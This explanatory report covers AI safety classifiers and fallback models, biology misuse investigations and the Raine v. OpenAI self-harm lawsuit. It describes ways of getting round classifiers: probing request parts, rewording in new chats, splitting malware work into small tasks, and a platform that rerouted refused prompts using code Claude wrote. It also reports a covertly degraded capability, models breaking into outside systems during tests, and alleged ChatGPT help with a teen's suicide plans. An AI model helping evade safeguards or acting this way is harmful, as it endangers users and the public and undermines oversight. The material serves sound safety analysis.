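Suppose a company has built a study app on Fable 5, and a student types in the question about influenza strains. If a classifier flags the question before the model has written anything, the app receives a response with no answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer guide, explains that the response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, along with a category and a one-sentence explanation. Developers can show the explanation to users, but its wording can change, so they should build any rules on the category instead.

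| Category | What the request could do | Charge if the refusal comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Break another part of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

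Some refusals fit none of the five and come without a category.

The category lets a developer handle each danger differently. The app can retry a cyber refusal on another model, or tell a professional user about trusted access. A reasoning_extraction refusal calls for a new prompt instead, because developers often cause it by asking the model to write out its reasoning in a separate field. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for that category.

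The category does not identify the part of the request that triggered the flag. The app sends much more than the student's question, including its own instructions, the conversation so far and any attached files. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, even search results and connected tools. The question may be fine, and a virology chapter that the app attached may have triggered the flag. To find out, the developer would have to remove one part at a time and resend the request, which is also how an attacker would look for a gap in the checks. The response has no severity or confidence score either.

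### What happens on a retry

Anthropic's own apps switch to an Opus model automatically and notify the user. Outside developers have to ask for this fallback in every request. They can name up to three models that Anthropic permits, or let Anthropic choose one for the category. The response then includes the name of the model that answered.

The student's next question may go straight to the fallback model, even if it is about plant cells. For about an hour, Anthropic keeps a record of which model answered the conversation and skips Fable 5, because the flagged question is still in the history and would probably trigger the classifier again. This avoids repeated refusals, but a mistaken flag can lower the quality of the answers for a whole study session.

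The record covers only the flagged conversation. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer describes asking Fable 5 about a debugging method and getting a cybersecurity flag. The request went to Opus, which did not recognize the method. Fable 5 helped after the programmer opened a new chat and explained what had happened. This is convenient for a harmless user, but an attacker can also open a new chat and reword the request.

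### When fallback is better than a block

A block takes away the whole answer, but fallback takes away only the difference between two models. Anthropic said at launch that a reply from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The earlier cost calculation shows when this matters. Let f be the harmless user's loss from fallback as a share of the loss from a block, and let r be the share of the harm that remains when the weaker model answers. The expected loss from fallback is then:

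(1 − p) × f × B + p × r × L

In the earlier invented example, fallback made a harmless user 0.2 units worse off and removed four-fifths of the harm, so f and r are both 0.2. With B = 1, the best response depends on the probability of harm as follows.

| Loss from a missed harm | Allow if the probability is | Fall back if it is | Block if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | below 1.2% | 1.2% to 17% | above 17% |
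| 1,000 units | below 0.025% | 0.025% to 0.4% | above 0.4% |

Fallback to a weaker model is the best choice when a flag is too likely to be right to ignore but not likely enough to justify a block. A flag that is right 1.9% of the time justifies fallback at the lower stakes and a block at the higher ones. Fallback can be the best choice only if the share of the harm that remains and the share of the answer's value that harmless users lose add up to less than 100%. If the weaker model left 90% of the harm in place and harmless users lost 20% of the answer's value, one of the other two options would always be at least as good.

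The value of r depends on what the weaker model can do. Fable 5's zero scores on cyberattack tests came from a mode that blocked flagged requests without passing them to another model. Anthropic reports that with fallback switched on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An attacker therefore gets Opus-level help, unless Opus refuses too. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, so r can rise each time Anthropic releases a better one.

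The weaker model's own safeguards therefore still matter. Anthropic's recent models all have the older, narrow classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so Opus, the weaker model, can refuse a request that Fable 5 has sent to it. Fable 5 can use a wide safety margin to divert doubtful requests, while Opus blocks the most clearly dangerous ones.

A flag can also come too late. If the classifier triggers after the user has started reading the answer, the text so far stays on the screen and the weaker model continues from it. By then, Fable 5 may have written the hardest part, leaving a step that the weaker model can manage.

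### The hidden limit on AI development

At launch, Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development" differently. This category covered work on the most advanced language models, including the infrastructure for training them and the design of AI chips. According to the original system card passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Users would not be notified.

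Anthropic's launch announcement listed the areas its classifiers covered but left this one out. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the company had not documented the limit, but the limit was on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

The company gave several reasons for restricting this work. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it. It also worried about speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds the national security argument that Claude should not help foreign adversaries optimize their AI chips.

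Those reasons explain the limit but not why Anthropic hid it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and produce very few false positives. According to the LessWrong post, automated jailbreak methods try many versions of a prompt and keep those that get past the classifier, and a notice shows them which attempts failed. The post also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cyber safeguards if secrecy works so well, since a missed cyberattack seems more serious.

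Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while other developers fell behind (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limit would also hinder people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the restriction strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

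The objection to secrecy had wider support. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help competitors but calls the hidden version a serious mistake. Users can't report a wrong flag if they don't know about it, so Anthropic doesn't learn of the error and has much less pressure to improve the classifier. AI safety researchers told the LessWrong author that they couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the limit, and that they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

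A hidden limit can also do more damage than a block. A researcher who is refused can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend weeks on a bad design. In the formula, f could then be above 1, and in that case the policy could never do better than an honest block. The argument about jailbreaks has some merit, but it doesn't remove this loss.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologized. The restriction stayed, but flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company warned that users might see more false positives. Another commenter on the LessWrong post soon got a fallback while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. They said the answer was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

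### What the published frequencies count

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. These figures measure different things, as do the rates that outside testers reported.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities |
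| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden limit on AI development would affect |
| About 8% | Tasks with a fallback in Artificial Analysis's set of 10 tests |
| About 35% | Tasks refused in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks |

A session with 20 requests counts as one affected session whether one request or all 20 trigger a fallback. If flags occurred at random, fallbacks in 5% of such sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster, since a biologist's session is mostly about biology. If half the requests in each affected session triggered a fallback, 2.5% of all requests would do so. If only 0.03% of requests triggered a fallback, at most 0.6% of sessions would be affected.

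Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would weaken responses to up to 30% of their requests. If they sent 1%, it would weaken responses to up to 3%. Either rate would be a serious problem for a laboratory that relied on the model. The visible safeguard probably affects a larger share of traffic, because Anthropic had to make it broader.

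### Who pays for a wrong flag

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier refused before any output. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for such refusals in the bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction categories. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If a refusal interrupts an answer in any category, the developer pays for the input and the text already written.

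At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request with 100,000 input tokens costs $1. A developer who uses fallback also pays for the weaker model's answer. Storing a long conversation for a new model normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the usual input price, but Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic charges only a tenth of the usual input price for the stored part when a request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

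The charge could discourage a hobbyist but not a state. An attacker would pay about $2,000 to send 200,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, which is about the number of attempts made in the red-teaming of Anthropic's cascade.

Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. Harmless users could still receive most of the charges in a category if correct flags are even rarer. Anthropic also blocks professional virology on purpose, so it may count refusing a vaccine researcher's request as correct and charge for it.

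The rule also changes Anthropic's financial incentive to avoid wrong flags. When refusals were free, Anthropic paid the computing cost of every wrong flag that came before any output. It still does for cyber, where free refusals suggest that it sees more wrong flags. In the three charged categories, customers now pay that cost and also get a later, poorer answer.

### Benchmarks and long tasks

Fallback makes a model's test score hard to interpret, because two models may have produced it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers dealt with this in June. Artificial Analysis published a blended score that included Opus's answers. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with fallback, which ranked second, and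 55.6% without it, which ranked 94th. So Opus correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5's classifiers had blocked them.

The blended score is closer to what a customer receives with fallback switched on, and the lower score shows what happens without it. Neither measures what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, which matters most for judging danger.

A tester can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a testing tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the tool's documentation, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. Inspect can stop with an error when a model refuses, and it records which model answered each request.

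Results can change from day to day even if the model stays the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on June 10 but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic can also change which fallback model it recommends. Researchers who want repeatable results should therefore name the fallback model and save the record of which model answered, though the classifiers may still change.

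Long tasks run by AI agents are more likely to trigger a wrong flag, because an agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one job. If each request had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, a job with 500 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag. The fallback model often can't read the first model's stored reasoning, so it may have to continue without knowing why the agent chose its plan. If the first model is interrupted while writing an instruction to an outside tool, the developer's software has to discard the incomplete instruction.

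Many agents pass parts of a job to other agents. Fallback settings don't carry over to those calls automatically, so one part may fail while the rest continues. In Claude Code, only the agent that gets the refusal switches models, so the finished work may come from both models. Ordinary monitoring can miss both the failures and the switches because the system reports a refusal as a successful response. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and look for a gap between the two counts.

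### How OpenAI reroutes cyber requests

OpenAI used fallback for cybersecurity before Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Legitimate security work and work unrelated to security could also trigger the switch. Developers could see in their request logs which model had answered. OpenAI first added on-screen notices to a test version of one programming tool and was still adding them elsewhere, so some users may have received the weaker model without noticing, although OpenAI had disclosed the policy.

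The safeguard applied to accounts as well as single requests. An affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, because not everyone would want to join the program.

When a classifier flags a GPT-5.6 request about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI runs a second automated check, and the model's answer continues if it passes. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this check. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. Users with harmless requests can therefore keep the stronger model if they wait, whereas a flag on Fable 5 sends the request straight to a weaker one.

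OpenAI still uses account-level checks. If an account sends many potentially risky requests, the extra check can temporarily run on everything the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests that have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. New flags can extend this period, and activity in the programming tool Codex can affect the same person's use of ChatGPT. A security researcher could therefore face delays when asking for help with an ordinary email because of earlier, legal work.

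## Investigating accounts after biology flags

OpenAI's account-level checks respond to how much potentially risky traffic an account sends. Human investigators can also examine who is using the account and what its requests amount to as a whole. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five investigations into research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outside scientists can't check its interpretation of the cases.

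### A blocked grant proposal

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain, and study changes that help it spread and evade the immune system. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

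The block had already stopped the request. Anthropic's staff investigated further because of the applicants' affiliation, which a biology flag does not include. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic offers no service in the countries where this research was done, so the platform sent its traffic through US servers. It also used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content of its users' exchanges. Much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from the platform's developers, who used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that lacked zero data retention. The developers described academic researchers as customers who were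 sensitive to blocking, and they had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned every account it linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. They created a software test to check that a prompt Claude normally rejects went to a more permissive model instead. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

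The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups. These described the altered virus mainly as losing functions rather than gaining them, which could be accurate or a way to make the work sound safer. Anthropic concluded only that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### What the account adds to the flag

In the other four cases, the researchers used Claude without being stopped, at least on some models.

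| Research | What the biology classifiers did | What investigators learned about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant | Blocked all the exchanges about the grant | Military institute; hidden location; refused requests sent elsewhere |
| Bird flu in mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the user stayed on weak ones | Credible institution; hidden location; privacy-focused email; thousands of messages over several weeks |
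| Viruses related to smallpox | Did not block the grant application | State-associated laboratory; reseller account with more than a dozen customers |
| Venom molecules | Mostly did not block | State-supported program; hidden location; stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly did not block | National research program; deliberately vague progress reports |

The bird flu case and the student's question both concern influenza, and each of the researcher's messages, taken alone, may have looked no worse than the student's. But over several weeks, the researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to airborne spread in mammals, and the labels on the data suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would find it hard to tell the researcher from the student, but a person who reads the whole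 record can.

The same is true outside biology. An Iranian group in the threat report split malicious software development into small web-development tasks. Claude refused nine in ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who similarly says that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon and instead get specialized help a little at a time.

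Account reviews can also find work that the classifiers weren't meant to stop. Anthropic designed the classifiers in these cases mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifiers let through most of the work on new venoms and toxins. Reviewing only flagged accounts could therefore have missed both researchers.

### Why the investigators could not establish intent

Anthropic says the people in its five cases are working scientists and does not claim that they meant any harm. Even a complete record of their exchanges might not show whether anyone intended harm, because a scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

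Anthropic acted on the combination of sensitive research and concealment. In the venom and toxin cases, its formal reason for the bans was that the accounts were used from an unsupported region. A company can enforce that rule without proving that the research was meant for weapons, but the rule also excludes harmless scientists in the same country.

Concealment is weaker evidence of danger when harmless people often do it too. Suppose 1% of researchers whose work triggers a flag are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous ones hide their location but only 10% of the others do. A flagged researcher who hides their location then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. But where Anthropic offers no service, almost everyone who uses Claude has to hide their location, so the share who do is close to 100% in both groups and the chance stays at about 1%.

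Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. If these users also hid their locations, as they would need to do to get around the regional ban, most of the people hiding their locations were doing nothing that worried Anthropic.

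Sending refused prompts to another model is more informative than hiding a location, because it gets around a rule about dangerous content rather than a rule about countries. Frustrated but harmless researchers might also do this, and the platform's developers described the problem as excessive refusals. That explanation would be more convincing for Fable 5 at launch than for the Claude models in these cases, which had much narrower biology classifiers.

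The researcher in the toxin case told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in quarterly progress reports. This hid the identity of the toxin and proteins from the reports' readers more than from Anthropic, which could see the exchanges. The researcher may have wanted to protect unpublished results from competitors, or may have had something worse to hide. The exchanges alone don't show which, but an investigator who could interview the researcher or the funder might find out.

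### Bans, weaker models and shared warnings

The chikungunya platform's return after a ban shows that bans do little against an operator with a supply of new accounts. A ban can do more harm to an honest researcher, who may not know how to get another account or may not want to break the rules to get one.

Banning a reseller also affects all its customers. The reseller account behind the grant application on viruses related to smallpox served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour. The proposal was to remove a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system. This would weaken the virus, but knowing what the gene does could also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. The other customers may have been working on something different.

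According to Anthropic, the researcher in the bird flu case used Claude Sonnet 4 because classifiers on its stronger models blocked this kind of work, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. The restriction came from ordinary blocking rather than a penalty on the account. Leong, however, reports that Anthropic deliberately restricted suspicious accounts to older models such as these two.

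The models' limited ability in biology had much the same effect as fallback. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. The share of harm that remains, r in the earlier formula for fallback, was therefore low. The estimate is Anthropic's own and covers two models that could not do expert biology. This protection will shrink as a company's weakest models improve.

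A ban applies only to one company's models, while sharing findings can help other companies and governments act. When Claude refused requests from the chikungunya platform, the platform sent them to another company's model, so that company was in a better position to stop them. Governments can investigate a laboratory, which an AI company can't. But a warning is harder to withdraw than a ban, and the people it concerns may never know that a company has reported them.

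Anthropic concludes from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm, and that the most advanced biology help belongs in trusted access programs. It also wants providers to keep enough data to detect misuse. Keeping that data would help investigators but would also give providers access to the unpublished research of harmless scientists.

### How scientists and biosecurity experts replied

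Experts disagreed about how to interpret the five cases. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release and called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes well beyond Anthropic's claim.

*Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson's essay for the group Biosafety Now, collects several more skeptical replies. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons program. He would want to know the researchers' publication records and interests, their institutions and funding, and whether the country had an active program. Anthropic had some of this information, but because it withheld the names, Koblentz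 could not look up the rest.

Kristian Andersen, another scientist quoted in the essay, described the work as basic research. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that in every example he had seen, researchers could have achieved the result without AI, although AI makes the methods available to more people. His objection concerns how much Claude's answers added, which is part of L, the harm from letting a dangerous exchange through. Anthropic described Claude's help in the bird flu case as mostly clerical, which supports his objection. But Eloit also thought the risk of AI finding entirely new ways to make viruses more harmful was very real.

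Wain-Hobson objects that none of those interviewed mentioned the concealment, which he considers uncharacteristic of conscientious researchers. This is a fair criticism of anyone who judges the cases by their science alone, but he does not distinguish hiding a location, which any user in an unsupported country has to do, from evading a safety check.

The essay also quotes a critic who worries that companies can decide a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". The chikungunya work continued after the bans, so Anthropic's power is more limited than the critic fears. It can withdraw a useful tool, but a laboratory with its own staff, samples and funding can carry on. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic acted voluntarily and no legal guardrails protect against harmful use.

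### Eleven months without biology classifiers

All these investigations depended on some record of suspicious activity. For almost a year, Anthropic had none for a large group of people with access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report.

AI companies pay contractors to converse with models and rate the answers, which helps improve later versions. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

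A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no flags. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a separate incident, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without being blocked by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

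An outage like this is hard to notice because a switched-off classifier produces no flags, which can look like good behavior. But on platforms where people deliberately ask for dangerous content, seeing no flags at all should raise suspicion. A developer could also send known harmful test requests through every access route and check that each one triggers the classifier.

### What a later search can establish

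Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
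| Other use | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found a handful of conversations with dual-use potential but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The search is good evidence that contractors did not openly and repeatedly ask for help with weapons. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, because nobody knows how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. The search also apparently covered what people wrote but not Claude's answers. Cunningham and colleagues found with Anthropic's live classifiers that a classifier can detect some harms only by reading the question and the answer together.

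The search was also much more selective than a live classifier. At the 0.05% refusal rate from the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 refusals. The comparison is rough, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors may ask about different things than ordinary users do. Still, a search for only high-risk transcripts reveals little about the milder requests that a live system would also have blocked.

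The small red-teaming sample is a more serious weakness. Finding no clear misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with clear misuse in up to about 34 of the 378. Anthropic also thought an attacker could probably have gotten a red-teaming job as cover. Staff could have read all 378 transcripts in far less time than they would have needed to do the original search by hand.

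Those exercises could also have helped estimate the search's recall. If Anthropic knows which red-teamers asked for dangerous biology, it can calculate the share of their transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. Real attackers may disguise their requests better, so recall for them could be lower.

An earlier retrospective search by Anthropic was incomplete. After some of its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts and scanned about 141,000 of them. The agent missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic found them only while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Checking every message from the contractors avoided this mistake, but the result still depended on Sonnet 5's judgment.

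Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, did not consider the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low, even though the search found no clear misuse. For the earlier rating, Anthropic had assumed that safeguards covered traffic they did not cover, and it says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

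The blogger thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the possibility of similar mistakes is the main worry. He suspects that someone who claims to have bypassed the classifiers may well have found a route where they don't run, rather than a jailbreak. Red-teaming the classifiers would not reveal such a route, because it tests only traffic that reaches them.

A later search can correct a company's estimate of its risk and identify people to investigate, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given. It also works only if the company kept the exchanges. Anthropic could search the contractors' transcripts months later, but it may have had no comparable records for the scientists on the chikungunya platform because of the zero-data-retention service.

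## Self-harm flags in ChatGPT

When a classifier flags self-harm, the person most at risk is usually the user, whereas Anthropic's investigators wanted to know whether a user might endanger other people. A refusal or a ban may leave a user at risk of self-harm worse off. In one lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who died say that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages for months and nobody stepped in.

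### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The figures below are all allegations from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC.

| What the family alleges | Figure |
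|---|---|
| Messages that OpenAI's system flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flags with a confidence above 50% | 181 |
| Flags with a confidence above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week in December 2024 | 2 or 3 |
| Flagged messages per week by April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph he uploaded | 0% |
| Conversations that OpenAI's systems stopped | None |

If these figures are right, more than half of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less, so the threshold was fairly low. A low threshold makes sense for a danger this serious, but only if a flag leads to some response. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused to reproduce a copyrighted book and to draw a public figure, so OpenAI could block an answer, though refusing one request is much simpler than deciding how to respond to a person in distress.

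OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The counts of 377 flags and more than 100 referrals could both be accurate. The referrals don't resolve the family's complaint, which is that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted a person.

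In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with earlier claims against Meta. Oregon also sued in November, citing Adam's death. The family's case does not appear to have gone to trial by then.

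### Adding up flags over time

A classifier that scores each message separately can't detect that a person is getting worse. A remark about feeling empty may deserve a low score in a homework session and a much higher one after weeks of talk about death. According to the complaint, the final photograph showed Adam's preparations, and the earlier messages made its meaning clear. A classifier that received only the photograph would have lacked that context, although the score of 0% suggests that it also failed to recognize what the picture showed.

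Long conversations can also make ChatGPT less safe. On the day the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly mention a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later, and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how severe content was. The family's lawyers say that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Conversation length may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI built its newer tests around cases that its models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

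Several moderate scores from one person can be stronger evidence of danger than a single high score. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in serious danger in a given month, that a high score multiplies the odds of danger by 20, and that a moderate score doubles them.

| Evidence about one user | Odds multiplied by | Probability of serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| One moderate score | 2 | 0.2% |
| One high score | 20 | 2.0% |
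| Ten moderate scores, treated as independent | 1,024 | 51% |
| Ten moderate scores, treated as one pattern | 60 | 5.7% |

The 51% comes from doubling the odds ten times, which is a mistake because the ten messages aren't independent. A novelist who sends one scene about a suicide will probably send nine more, and the tenth adds almost no evidence about whether the novelist is in danger. A better method is to compare how often the whole pattern occurs among users in danger and among everyone else. The last row assumes that 30% of users in danger send at least ten such messages in a month, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The pattern then multiplies the odds by 60, three times as much as the high score does, but the user is still far more likely to be safe than in danger. To estimate those two percentages, a developer would need many users' histories and would need to know what happened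 to those users, which a chatbot company seldom learns.

The number of flags also depends on how much a person writes. The lawyers say Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. If each chat is one message, about 1% of his messages were flagged in both months, and a system that tracked only this share would not have detected the increase. But a raw count can overstate the risk for someone who writes a lot. The classifier in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless content, would produce about ten false flags a week for a user who sent 300 harmless messages a day.

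If the complaint is accurate, a simple rule that sent an account to a reviewer after its third flag above 90% confidence would have sent Adam's, though the complaint's totals don't show how early.

### Why ending the conversation can do harm

OpenAI's moderation service has three labels for self-harm, but each covers messages from people in very different situations. A widow describing her grief, a novelist, a nursing student, someone with a passing thought of self-harm and someone with an immediate plan may all trigger a flag. Most of them need an ordinary or kind answer. The person with a plan needs help quickly, and closing the chat doesn't provide it.

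The earlier rule for blocking assumed that a correct block does no harm. That is reasonable when the user wants to attack someone else, but a correct self-harm flag means the user is in danger, and ending the conversation may harm them. Suppose that a safe user suffers 0.1 units of harm from an unnecessary crisis message and 1 unit from a closed conversation. For a user in danger, suppose the expected harm is 1,000 units if ChatGPT carries on as usual, 600 if it ends the conversation and 400 if it responds supportively and suggests a crisis line. The supportive response is then better than ending the conversation for both groups, however likely the flag is to be correct.

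This result assumes that the supportive response leaves less harm than ending the conversation, which is true only if the model handles the conversation well. If the figures are swapped, so that the supportive response leaves 600 units of harm and ending the conversation leaves 400, ending it becomes the better choice once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.45%. The Raine family in effect argues that ending the conversation leaves less harm. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans and gave him practical help with them. Their suit asks that ChatGPT automatically end conversations in which users discuss methods, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also warn that chatbots can encourage emotional dependency and reinforce harmful thinking, particularly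 in people with a history of mental health problems.

A developer can also train its model to withhold dangerous details but continue the conversation. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy, and that it automatically blocks answers its classifiers identify as breaking those rules. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI weakened this approach in May 2024 by replacing outright refusals with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. By their own account, the new instruction still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the model could follow both parts at once over hundreds of messages.

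### How common these conversations are

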